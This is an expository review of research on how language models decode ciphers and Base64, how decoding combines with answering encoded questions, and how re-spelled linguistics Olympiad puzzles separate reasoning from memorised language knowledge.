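McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem a language model is trained to solve, and expect the model's behaviour to resemble a solution. They do not claim that the model calculates a prior and a likelihood. Their account predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, and it does not explain some errors, such as words from the instructions appearing in the decoded text.

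### Decoding one letter at a time

Most of these tests asked for the answer straight away. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested what changes when a model writes out intermediate steps. They built seven-letter strings from exactly two GPT-4 tokens, one of three letters and one of four, so that differences in tokenization would not affect the results. They then sorted the strings by probability into five bins of 150. The most likely bin held words such as "mariner" and "paywall", and the least likely held strings such as "xcbrouw". They encoded the words at all 25 shifts and tested GPT-4 on 100 words from each bin, using four kinds of prompt:

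- The standard prompt gave one solved example, "fgnl" for "stay".
- The letter-by-letter prompt also worked through the example, turning f into s, g into t, n into a and l into y.
- The arithmetic prompt listed a number for each letter. The model had to convert each letter to its number, subtract the shift and convert the result back.
- The number prompt left out letters entirely. The model received a sequence such as 5, 6, 13, 11 and had to turn it into 18, 19, 0, 24.

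With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts. The letter-by-letter prompt raised its average to 32%, and the arithmetic prompt raised it further. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on the number version, which is the same task without the alphabet.

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had the reasoning ability it needed, so a model that simply followed the rule would have scored nearly 100% on letters too. They also consider the jump from zero to 32% too large for memory to explain. At least some of the difficulty must come from working with letters. The number prompt also spelled out the subtraction, so comparing letters with numbers changes two things at once, but the arithmetic prompt spelled it out too and still fell short. A number sequence also has no similar, familiar word for the model to guess instead.

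At rot-13 with the letter-by-letter prompt, GPT-4 got 70% of the most likely words right and 26% of the least likely. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues also recorded whether the written steps were correct, and these counts show where the difference arose. Each row covers 100 words:

| Shift and words | Steps all correct | Final answer correct | Wrong steps, correct answer | Correct steps, wrong answer |
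|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, most likely | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Rot-4, least likely | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Rot-13, most likely | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Rot-13, least likely | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

At rot-13, GPT-4's steps were fully correct for 16 words in each bin. It decoded the individual letters of "mariner" no better than those of "xcbrouw", and the whole gap between 70% and 26% arose when it put the letters together.

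If errors in the steps are independent, getting 16% of seven-letter words fully right corresponds to about 77% accuracy per letter, or five or six correct letters in a typical word. That is often enough to guess the rest of a real word, but the same guessing introduces errors when the string is nonsense. At rot-4, GPT-4 wrote correct steps for 21 of the least likely strings and then gave a wrong answer for 14 of them. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a model that works out S, T, A and Z and then writes "STAY".

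They also report that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but at these two shifts, that is true only of the least likely strings at rot-4.

The written steps still mattered, even when they contained mistakes. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each one, its accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt. GPT-4 needed to write out the actual letters, because having more tokens to compute with was not enough.

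By contrast, GPT-4 did about as well when the example in the prompt was wrong, whether its decoded letters were replaced with random ones or the example for rot-13 used a shift of 14. The model seems to have taken only the layout from the example and relied on its training for the cipher itself.

### How good is the case for noisy reasoning?

Prabhakar and colleagues describe GPT-4's method as a mixture of memory, guessing and "noisy reasoning", in which the model follows the rule but may make an error in each hidden step, so longer shifts produce more mistakes. Part of their evidence is that accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25, as it would if the model counted in the shorter direction. Accuracy also jumped at 13, which they attribute to memory.

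To separate the causes, they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct answer:

```
correct ~ input_logprob + output_logprob + shift_freq
          + shift_level + min(shift_level, 26 - shift_level)
```

The first two factors are the log probabilities of the ciphertext and the plaintext, and the third is how often the shift appears in C4. The last is the shift distance in the shorter direction around the alphabet, which is 6 for rot-20. Every factor except the ciphertext's log probability had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵).

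The regression is evidence that distance matters separately from frequency and likelihood. It is weaker evidence of how much each matters, because with 12,500 answers (100 words from each of five bins at 25 shifts) even a small effect can be highly significant. It also relies on shifts being about as common in GPT-4's training data as in C4.

More importantly, lower accuracy at greater distances doesn't show that the model was counting. In text that recites the alphabet, G comes right after F but T comes much later, so a model could have learned close neighbours better than distant ones. If it looked up each answer in a single operation, its accuracy would fall with distance in much the same way.

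GPT-4's results at rot-4 and rot-13 allow a rough check of the counting hypothesis. Decoding seven letters takes 28 single-place moves at rot-4 and 91 at rot-13. At rot-4, GPT-4's steps were fully correct for 26% of the most likely words. If each move carried the same risk of error, that figure should have fallen to about 1% at rot-13, but it was 16%. The simplest version of the hypothesis therefore fails at rot-13, although memory could explain the difference.

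Prabhakar and colleagues also found a pattern in some of GPT-4's errors. At shifts of 20 to 23, its wrong letters clustered at the result of moving the right distance in the wrong direction. For example, "m" at rot-20 decodes to "s", which a solver can reach by going back 20 places or, as a shortcut, forward 6. Going back 6 gives "g". A model that makes this mistake appears to be misapplying the shortcut, which looks more like faulty reasoning than failed recall. But the same errors appeared with the arithmetic prompt, whose formula leaves no choice of direction, so something besides the written calculation must have helped determine the letter.

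Shifting letters in the wrong direction does no harm at rot-13, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. Some of the jump in accuracy at 13 could therefore come from this symmetry rather than from memory. Symmetry doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because GPT-4 also decoded whole sentences well at shifts of 1 and 3 but failed at 2.

Better evidence of a second route to the answer comes from the least likely strings. At rot-13, GPT-4 wrote faulty steps for 84 of them but still gave the correct answer for 19 of those. At rot-4 this happened once. Knowing English could not have helped GPT-4 guess "xcbrouw", and it had probably never seen that string in rot-13. If this was memory, GPT-4 must have remembered something smaller than words, such as a table of letters or short fragments. A complete table of 26 letters would decode any rot-13 message perfectly,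 so there is little difference between remembering the cipher and knowing its rule until the shift changes.

Prabhakar and colleagues' final evidence concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. They report GPT-4's rot-13 accuracy as 30.0% at temperature 0 and 0.33% at temperature 1. Such a steep fall would be surprising, and the second figure may be a proportion that should read 33%, in which case the effect disappears.

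The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 had some general decoding ability. It wrote fully correct steps for about a fifth of the nonsense strings at rot-4, a shift it could hardly decode without writing out steps. Hidden counting is only one possible explanation for this ability.

### Do the effects persist in reasoning models?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching correct answers, so it might train away a preference for likely ones. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview version of o1. On shift ciphers, o1 did far better than GPT-4 on both the least and most likely sentences, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely.

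The familiarity of the shift mattered much less than before. With likely sentences, the o1 preview decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the task had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they tried less likely sentences, and the model again did better on rot-13. One would expect this from Bayes' rule, because the weaker evidence at a rare shift causes errors only when the prior favours a wrong answer.

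OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where they tested this, the o1 preview used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more on rot-12 than on rot-13, even where its accuracy was almost the same. But when they compared common and rare versions of five tasks, the rare version clearly used more tokens in only two, shift ciphers and acronyms.

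*CipherBank* offers a different check on familiarity. Rot-13 and Atbash both divide the alphabet into 13 pairs and swap the letters in each pair, so neither rule is more complex once a solver knows it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary chatbot model, decoded 55% of the rot-13 texts and less than 1% of the Atbash ones. OpenAI's reasoning models did better on Atbash, with o1-mini decoding 68% of the Atbash texts and 46% of the rot-13 ones, and the full o1 showing the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, still did better on rot-13. These scores also depend on whether the model finds the rule, but they suggest that reasoning training can make a model much less reliant on a cipher being familiar.

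The nearest thing to a replication on later models comes from Musawi and Lu, who compared English words with nonsense words at several shifts. They tested GPT-4o in December 2024 with 25 texts of each kind. When they asked it to decode without restricting the format, it wrote out the letters one by one and got these results:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
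| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

GPT-4o decoded English best at Caesar's shift of 3, but it decoded nonsense no better at that shift than at the others. Knowing the letter table for a shift of 3 better should have helped it decode nonsense too, so the advantage looks like memory for whole words. However, with only 25 texts, the nonsense scores differ between shifts by two or three answers.

Another of their prompts asked for a complete table of letter substitutions before the answer. Every readable table that GPT-4o produced was correct, but it failed to apply the rule it had written out, encoding or decoding only 2% of English texts correctly at a shift of 9. Giving it 50 solved examples that together covered every letter barely helped either.

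Musawi and Lu also tested two reasoning models, and the transcripts suggest how a model that checks its work can still favour likely text. Alibaba's QwQ-32B often flagged its decoding of nonsense words as doubtful because the result was not English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, which they could test on only one text because its server was unstable, did the same several times before giving the correct plaintext. Checking whether a result reads well is a sensible way to catch mistakes in a real message, but it counts against the right answer when the plaintext is deliberately meaningless. McCoy and colleagues had similarly suggested that o1's hidden reasoning might favour chains that lead to plausible answers.

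DeepSeek-R1 did worse at encoding. In five attempts to shift "rakibo zlmqwe" by three places, it never produced the correct answer, "udnler coptzh". Several answers had the right letters but with two swapped, as in "copthz". Musawi and Lu report that it could produce correct intermediate steps and still get the final answer wrong, as GPT-4 had done with its nonsense strings.

These results may be weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which decode nearly all of *GardenBench*'s single words, including deliberately misspelt ones. Any remaining preference for likely text must be small when the message is short and the prompt states the rule. Long shuffled sentences would be a more sensitive test, because a model couldn't use the surrounding words to correct its mistakes. McCoy and colleagues found the o1 preview's weakness at rot-12 only when they combined that rare shift with unlikely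 sentences, so a test of newer models would need at least that combination to show whether the effect has gone.

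## Can a model act on an encoded instruction as well as it can decode it?

Most of the scores so far come from prompts that ask only for the plaintext, but someone who sends a chatbot an encoded question usually wants the answer. A model that decodes well and answers the same questions well in plain English could still fail when it has to do both at once.

### What two separate scores predict

Let A be the share of questions that a model answers correctly in plain English, and D the share of encoded questions that it decodes correctly when decoding is its only task. If the two steps succeed or fail independently, and combining them adds no difficulty, the model should answer A × D of the encoded questions correctly.

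Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the plain questions and decodes 80% of the encoded ones. Its predicted accuracy on the encoded questions is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%. If it actually answers 50% of them correctly, it falls 22 percentage points short.

The steps may well not be independent, since a long question full of unusual names can be hard both to decode and to answer. But such overlap makes the shortfall harder to explain. Out of 100 questions, the model can't answer 10 and can't decode 20. If the 10 are all among the 20, it can do both steps for 80 questions. If the two groups don't overlap, it can still do both for 70, so it should get at least 70 right. A score of 50 means that it got at least 20 questions wrong that it could both decode and answer.

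The gap could have several causes. The model may have decoded the question without answering it, as some chatbots did with the Base64 sum, or it may have refused. It may also have had less room to write out its steps. If the decoding test let the model write out each letter and the combined test allowed only an answer, the tests differ in both the task and the room for intermediate steps.

Small decoding errors and lucky guesses can also hide a gap. *LLMs Understand Base64* also tried the question "What is the capital of Finland?" in Base64. A model that read this as "What is the captal of Finland?" would fail an exact-match decoding test but could still answer "Helsinki". With four answer options, a model would guess about a quarter of the undecoded questions correctly, which raises the prediction in the example from 0.72 to 0.77.

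A cleaner method is to score only the questions the model decoded correctly, and compare its answers to the encoded versions with its answers to the same questions in plain English. If all 50 correct answers in the example came from the 80 decoded questions, the model got 62.5% of those right. Its plain-English accuracy on the same 80 must be between 87.5% and 100%. Using the same questions matters because the questions a model can decode may be shorter or simpler than the rest.

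Researchers use this method for other two-step questions. A model may know who wrote a book and when that person was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of examples where a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues documented such a gap in GPT-3 models in 2022.

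Filtering the questions can leave very few. In one test in *Composition Collapse* (2026), which used facts about dates, models answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8% of cases. They still got the main question wrong in 88.9% of those cases, but that failure rate describes only about a fifth of the original cases. The experiment also excluded questions about fictional people and places, because models knew none of the facts needed for the separate steps. A cipher that a model can't read at all poses the same problem, because it leaves no decoded questions for testing the next step.

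Some apparent failures to combine steps are grading errors. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a composition gap in 33–48% of its groups of maths problems, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 attributed about a quarter of these cases to faulty grading or answer formats, and removing them left 24–37%. At least one of the remaining failures looks genuine. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, solved both intermediate steps in all eight attempts. It then failed the whole problem in all eight attempts, even with both intermediate answers in the prompt. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts, so the prompt contained enough information.

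### One question with a Base64 answer

In February 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *My benchmark for large language models*, which introduced nearly 100 tests based on his own conversations with chatbots. One test gave models a Base64 string and told them to think about the answer and type only that answer, also in Base64. The string decodes to "What is one year after when President george washington born?"

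Washington was born in 1732, so the answer is 1733, or `MTczMw==` in Base64. A model had to decode the question, recall the year, add one and encode the result without writing down any working. A program then decoded the reply and looked for "1733", so a reply in plain digits would have failed.

In the stored outputs, one model failed mostly by repeating the question in a garbled form. Its replies decoded to phrases such as "Whather is after where george washing to born?" and "Hello is nee fater when President george washington borg?" In one attempt it returned the question unchanged, and in another it wrote the Base64 for "The answer".

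The garbled replies contain more evidence of decoding than their score suggests. In the question, the letters of "President" fall across different groups of three than they do in the "Hello" reply, so the Base64 characters differ:

```
question     IFBy  ZXNp  ZGVu  dCBn
decodes to   " Pr" "esi" "den" "t g"

reply        UHJl  c2lk  ZW50
decodes to   "Pre" "sid" "ent"
```

The model seems to have decoded the first version and correctly encoded the words again from a new starting position, since it could not have produced the second version by copying characters from the first. It also did this for "george washington". Its decoding and encoding both partly worked, but it never answered the question.

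A different model replied in confident English and misread the question. In one attempt it decoded the string as "How many letters are in the English alphabet?", answered 26, and encoded that as `MWY=`, which decodes to "1f". In other attempts it decoded the same string as a question about the length of the word "base64" or about how to encode "hello world". These wrong decodings resemble the fluent but unrelated plaintexts that GPT-4 produced at rare shifts. The answer of 26 was right for the question the model had invented, so its main failure was in decoding, although it also encoded the answer incorrectly and did not follow the instruction to write only Base64.

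All of these replies count as the same failure in a pass-or-fail test. Carlini did not design the benchmark to tell them apart, and wrote that it did not matter whether a model had memorised an answer or worked it out. He used no special prompting because he wanted to know what happened when he just typed a question.

Carlini also said that models were very good at identifying Base64 and could even write in it directly. But none of the models he tested could identify text in uuencode, an older format that also splits three bytes into four groups of six bits. This result fits the evidence that familiarity matters, because a model that had learned only the arithmetic of Base64 would still need to recognise the unfamiliar format.

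These results are from early 2024. The newer chatbots that obeyed Sweigart's rot-13 message had an easier task in one way, because they could reply in plain English.

### Ordinary exam questions with encoded words

One question is not enough to determine A or D. *CryptoX* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' scores on existing tests changed when some of the words were encoded. The tests covered competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, reasoning puzzles, short programming tasks and finding facts in a long document.

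For each question, a program picked five or ten words at random and replaced each of their letters with three emoji. The letter A, for example, became a grinning face, an apple and a car. The prompt included the full code table, so a model only had to look up each letter, rebuild the words and solve the problem.

The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that models from 2024 and early 2025 solved. The last column is the score with ten encoded words divided by the plain score.

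| Model | No words encoded | Five words | Ten words | Share of plain score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.0 | 89.7 | 84.5 | 87% |
| o3-mini | 96.0 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.4 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.8 | 66.3 | 60.7 | 81% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 76.0 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 82.6 | 41.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 34.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9% |

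Encoding words in the problems reveals differences between models that the original test does not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did almost equally well on the plain problems, but with ten words encoded, Claude solved 61% and GPT-4o only 36%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did better than both on the plain problems and much worse than both on the encoded ones.

Shi and colleagues summarize each model's results by plotting its score against the number of encoded words, from zero to ten, and measuring the area under the curve. o1 had the largest area at 4.05, compared with 3.67 for o3-mini and 2.73 for GPT-4o. But the area also depends on how well a model answers the plain questions, so a model that does well on those can still have a large area even if encoding hurts it badly. The share of its plain score that a model keeps is a better measure of the effect of encoding.

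This share is also the value of D at which A × D matches the result. If GPT-4o decoded 48% of the problems well enough to solve them, decoding errors alone would explain its score. Even a modest error rate could produce that figure, since a model that decodes each word correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten words right in about 48% of problems. Shi and colleagues measured decoding by how many words the model's version shared with the original. They didn't count fully decoded questions, so their measure doesn't show whether GPT-4o lost anything by combining the steps.

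The same calculation predicts that GPT-4o would keep about 69% of its plain score with five encoded words, but it kept 63%. The extra loss may come from the code table, which makes the prompt much longer as soon as any words are encoded. The average mathematics prompt grew from 442 characters to 1,411 with five encoded words, but only to 1,471 with ten.

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of combining the steps more directly. They had models either decode a question and then answer it in a separate turn, or do both in a single reply. The stronger models generally did better with two turns. Both versions require the same decoding and the same knowledge, so this is evidence that combining the steps hurts performance. The two-turn version may help simply because it forces the model to write out a clean copy of the question before answering.

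Models sometimes don't need to decode every word. One of the multiple-choice questions was "Which of these three elements has the most mass per nucleon?", with hydrogen, iron and uranium among the options. Encoding "three", "has", "the", "most" and "mass" leaves "Which of these … elements … per nucleon?" A model that knows physics could guess that the question is about mass and choose hydrogen, but it could also guess that it is about binding energy and choose iron. The words left readable may partly explain why scores fell less on multiple-choice questions than on mathematics. With ten words encoded, GPT-4o's multiple-choice score fell from 86% to 75%, and DeepSeek-R1's only from 93% to 91%.

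Requiring a different form of answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's score much more. When it had to give the number of the correct option instead of the letter (1 for A), its score fell to 61% even with nothing encoded. It probably ignored the instruction or wrote its answer in a form that the grading program didn't accept, much as the Claude models did on *GardenBench*. A model that solves 90% of competition problems can presumably convert A to 1. Its low score on the encoded version of that task is therefore weak evidence about its ability to decode.

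The programming results are another reason for caution. Shi and colleagues write that scores fell for all models as they encoded more words, but o3-mini's programming score rose from 47% to 60% when they encoded five words. Encoding part of a task should not make it easier, so something else about the prompts, the sampling or the grading must have raised the score. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the results may therefore not be meaningful.

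The strongest models' scores fell most in the long-document test. The researchers hid three sentences, such as "Figs are one of the secret ingredients needed to build the perfect pizza", in about 65,000 characters of text. Nearly every leading model found all three when nothing was encoded. With ten encoded words, o1 fell from almost 100% to 43%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 99% to 16%. The same models handled ten encoded words far better in a short mathematics problem. So a model's decoding accuracy seems to depend on what else it has to do, whereas A × D treats it as fixed.

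None of these models is current. Leading models in 2026 decode single words almost perfectly when the prompt states the rule, so A × D now predicts scores on encoded questions close to those on plain ones, at least for short questions. A large gap between the two scores in a current model would be much stronger evidence than it was for GPT-4o that the model has trouble combining the steps.

### Does decoding happen inside the model?

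A reader can see that a model decoded a question if it writes out the plaintext before answering, but if it answers straight away, researchers have to look at its internal activity. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations hold whatever the model has worked out so far.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for meaningful patterns in the activations of a very small, one-layer language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. One feature responded to Arabic script, for example, and another to DNA sequences.

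With a list of 512 features, they found one for Base64. With 4,096, it split into three:

- One responded mainly to letters within Base64 strings.
- One responded mainly to digits, and made the model less likely to predict another digit next. Two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token, so a token with one digit is usually followed by something else.
- One responded to Base64 that encodes readable text. It reacted strongly to `ICAgICAg`, which is six spaces.

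Bricken and colleagues identified the third feature by decoding the strings that most strongly activated each of the three. Only the third feature's strings contained readable text. A separately trained model had a Base64 feature very similar to the one for letters, so that feature was not specific to one training run. Forcing a feature to stay active made the model write the matching kind of text.

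The model could have learned to tell which strings contained text without decoding them, because readable text leaves recognisable patterns in Base64. For instance, if a group of three characters starts with a lower-case letter, its Base64 form always starts with Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e. The experiment shows that even a tiny model can distinguish types of Base64, which would help it notice an encoded prompt but not necessarily read it.

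Shi and colleagues used the logit lens to look for decoded words in larger models. A model normally turns activations into token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers, to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there. Shi and colleagues added up the probabilities of tokens in the decoded words and, separately, of tokens in the answer. The total for the decoded words peaked in an earlier layer than the total for the answer. They conclude that models translate the question first and then solve it.

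The order of the peaks fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak. The plots for decoded words use a scale that stops below 2%, whereas the answers reach 40% or more. The total for decoded words also includes the opening fragments of each word, such as "wa" for "water", and the encoded words are often common ones such as "the", which a model might favour anyway. Comparing the results with prompts that contain a wrong code table would show how much of the signal comes from decoding. One of the models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, got only 27% of the four-option questions right with five encoded words, barely better than guessing.

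The method also has limits. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which used it to study how models choose between writing systems, warns that the method's readings can be unreliable, especially in early layers. The paper treats them as signs of what information is present, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

### Learning a substitution from examples

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a control that makes the role of the cipher clearer. The researchers gave models solved examples of a task and then a new case, to test in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt without further training. They replaced some of the words in both the examples and the new case with unrelated words, without telling the models how the words had been replaced.

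In the reversible version, each word always had the same replacement, so every "love" became "today". In the irreversible version, each occurrence got a new random replacement, so "love" might become "today" in one place and "river" in the next. Both versions replaced the same words and so damaged the text to a similar degree, but only the reversible one had a pattern to learn. A model that doesn't use that pattern should do about equally well on both.

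The researchers also swapped words only with others of similar frequency, because models tend to handle common words better. Where possible, they chose examples containing words the model would need for the new case.

The table gives the accuracy of four models with 20 examples, first for the irreversible version and then for the reversible one. The tasks were judging whether film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon reviews were positive, choosing the best ending for a passage (HellaSwag), and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande).

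| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

Fang and colleagues describe the gap as small but consistent. It is consistent for the reviews, where all four models gained 3 to 8 points, but the other two tasks produced five gains, two slight losses and a tie. Some models had little chance to show a gap on those two tasks, since guessing alone gives 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande.

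Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the Amazon reviews rose from 7.6 points with 20 examples to 10.1 with 50, as one would expect if the model was learning the substitutions. Its gain on HellaSwag did not grow. Fang and colleagues also tested an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, for a total of six models. Both were more accurate overall, but their gaps were about the same size.

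These gains are good evidence that models learned something from the consistent replacements, which they can't have memorised because the substitutions were random. The gains are weaker evidence that the models decoded anything. If "today" keeps appearing in positive reviews, a model can learn that "today" is a good sign without connecting it to "love". That shortcut doesn't work on HellaSwag, where the answer options change with each question, and Qwen 2.5 still gained 9.5 points there. But consistent replacement also preserves repetition. If a passage and its correct ending both mention a guitar, the same substitute appears in both, and a model could match them without knowing what the substitute stands for.

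Fang and colleagues then used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B to look for the substitutions. They replaced 30 common words in Amazon reviews and compared how the model ranked the original word and its substitute just before each replacement. At first it ranked the original word higher. After more examples of a reversible substitution, it ranked the substitute higher, for example putting "today" above "love" where an ordinary review would say "love". No such trend appeared with irreversible substitutions.

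This comes closer to showing that the model learned the cipher than a gain in accuracy does, although the model is predicting disguised words, not recovering the originals. Repetition could also explain part of the result, because language models tend to give higher probability to words that have already appeared often in the prompt, and only the reversible version repeats the same substitute many times. A stronger test would check whether the model predicts "today" where "love" belongs but not where "food" does. Fang and colleagues call the trends "promising, albeit weak", and report that the other methods they tried for examining the model's activations did not work.

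A much stronger model can fail to recover the plaintext from an unknown substitution. GPT-5.1, which misidentified enciphered Hindi and Turkish as English in *Rashid*, also had to decipher and translate the text. Its translations scored very low even though the prompt supplied word meanings. When the text used a non-Latin script, GPT-5.1 described the cipher as mapping English words or letters onto that script, so it had made an error before it started translating.

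## Does re-spelling a language puzzle separate reasoning from recall?

A model that knows a language can often answer puzzles about it without solving them. *Rashid* therefore used its cipher to hide languages that GPT-5.1 already knew, and the researchers wanted the model to fail at deciphering them.

The best-known puzzles of this sort come from Linguistics Olympiads, competitions for school students. *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026) traces them to a 1965 contest in the Soviet Union. The international competition had 43 participating countries and regions by 2025. A typical problem shows words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the student must work out the rules and use them to translate something new. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the organisers usually choose obscure languages so that no contestant has a head start.

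A language model may have seen even an obscure language in training. *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of linguistics Olympiad problems in more than 90 languages, most of which have little text available. Of the 19 puzzles that OpenAI's o1 solved completely, only four came from the two hardest levels. In *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, Majmudar and Filatova (2025) point to languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, and ask whether models were solving the puzzles or just translating from languages they knew. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the hardest problems also tend to use the most obscure languages.

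### Swapping letters without breaking the rules

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the advantage of already knowing a puzzle's language. They took 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and re-spelled each language by swapping its letters for one another. They used the same swaps throughout a problem and its answers, so a student can solve it through the same steps, but the words are no longer ones a model has seen. They also changed the language's name to "Language X" and removed cultural details that might identify it.

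Exchanging letters at random would ruin many of the problems. In Turkish, for example, the suffix that means "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use:

- After e or i, it is -siz.
- After o or u, it is -suz.
- After ö or ü, it is -süz.
- After a or ı, it is -sız.

The two vowels in each pair sound alike because the speaker's tongue and lips are in similar positions. For e and i, the tongue is forward and the lips are unrounded, while for o and u the tongue is back and the lips are rounded. Linguists call this kind of matching vowel harmony.

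The puzzle below shows how re-spelling can go wrong. The solver sees four words with and without the suffix, and must give the word for "homeless". One re-spelling moves the vowels in pairs, and the other splits the pairs. The consonants stay the same here to make the table easier to read, although the benchmark swaps them too.

| Meaning | Turkish | Re-spelled, pairs kept | Re-spelled, pairs split |
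|---|---|---|---|
| job, jobless | iş, işsiz | uş, uşsuz | ış, ışsız |
| salt, without salt | tuz, tuzsuz | tız, tızsız | tüz, tüzsüz |
| milk, without milk | süt, sütsüz | sit, sitsiz | sut, sutsuz |
| light, without light | ışık, ışıksız | üşük, üşüksüz | işik, işiksiz |
| home, homeless | ev, ? | ov, ? | ov, ? |
| Correct answer | evsiz | ovsuz | ovsız |

If the re-spelling keeps the pairs, a student can see that u takes -suz, reason that o is a similar vowel, and correctly answer "ovsuz". If it splits them, the same reasoning still gives "ovsuz", but the answer key has "ovsız".

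Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote a separate set of rules for each problem. In a Somali problem where a consonant changes after certain throat sounds, those throat sounds can be swapped only with each other. Letter combinations that stand for one sound, such as "sh", move as a unit. Words that resemble English stay the same if they help with the solution. In a problem on Taa, for example, many students started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the re-spelled problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

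The original problems contain 1,005 sub-questions. With up to six re-spellings of each problem, the total is 6,995. Scoring requires an exact match because partial credit would reward copying. In the language Ulwa, for instance, "kahma" means "iguana" and "kahmanama" means "your iguana" when speaking to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which is two letters short but uses the wrong possessive.

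### Larger drops for better-known languages

The best score fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the re-spelled ones, which GPT-5 achieved. The best score is lower still if only the lowest-scoring re-spelling of each question counts. GPT-5 got 81% at the easiest level but no more than 31% at the hardest.

Models did better on the re-spelled problems when they could reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with extended reasoning on and 30% with it off. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% on its high reasoning setting and 13% on its low one, though on the low setting it often ran out of tokens before answering. If the re-spelled problems tested only recall, extra reasoning should not have helped this much.

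The drops were largest for widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on both a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Khouja and colleagues used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text in each language a model had been trained on. At the two hardest levels, drops were significantly larger for languages with more speakers, both for reasoning models and for ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that a model resorts to guessing when it cannot work out a hard problem, and guesses better in a familiar language. The pattern varied between problems, and some re-spellings of a Navajo problem and a Tadaksahak problem raised scores.

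Contamination could also have raised scores on the original problems. To check this, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five difficult problems from the 2025 UK competition before anyone had published them online:

| Model | Original | Re-spelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 10% | 8% |

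All four models did worse on the re-spelled versions, although none of them could have memorised the answers. Five problems are too few to measure the size of the drop, but contamination cannot fully explain it.

### Checking the disguise and the tokens

Another check removed the examples needed to solve the problems, so any correct answers had to come from knowledge or luck. GPT-4o got 8% right in the original spelling and 2% after re-spelling, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 5% to 3%. With easily guessed answers, such as single digits, excluded, GPT-4o's scores were 7% and 1%. In one case, GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh without seeing any of the problem's examples.

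This is good evidence that the re-spelling blocks direct translation. It doesn't measure everything that knowledge contributes, because a model with partial knowledge of a language may need the examples to use that knowledge. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) introduces a finer version of the test that deletes individual examples and records which questions depend on each one. If a model still answers a question without the evidence for it, the model must have used something other than the puzzle.

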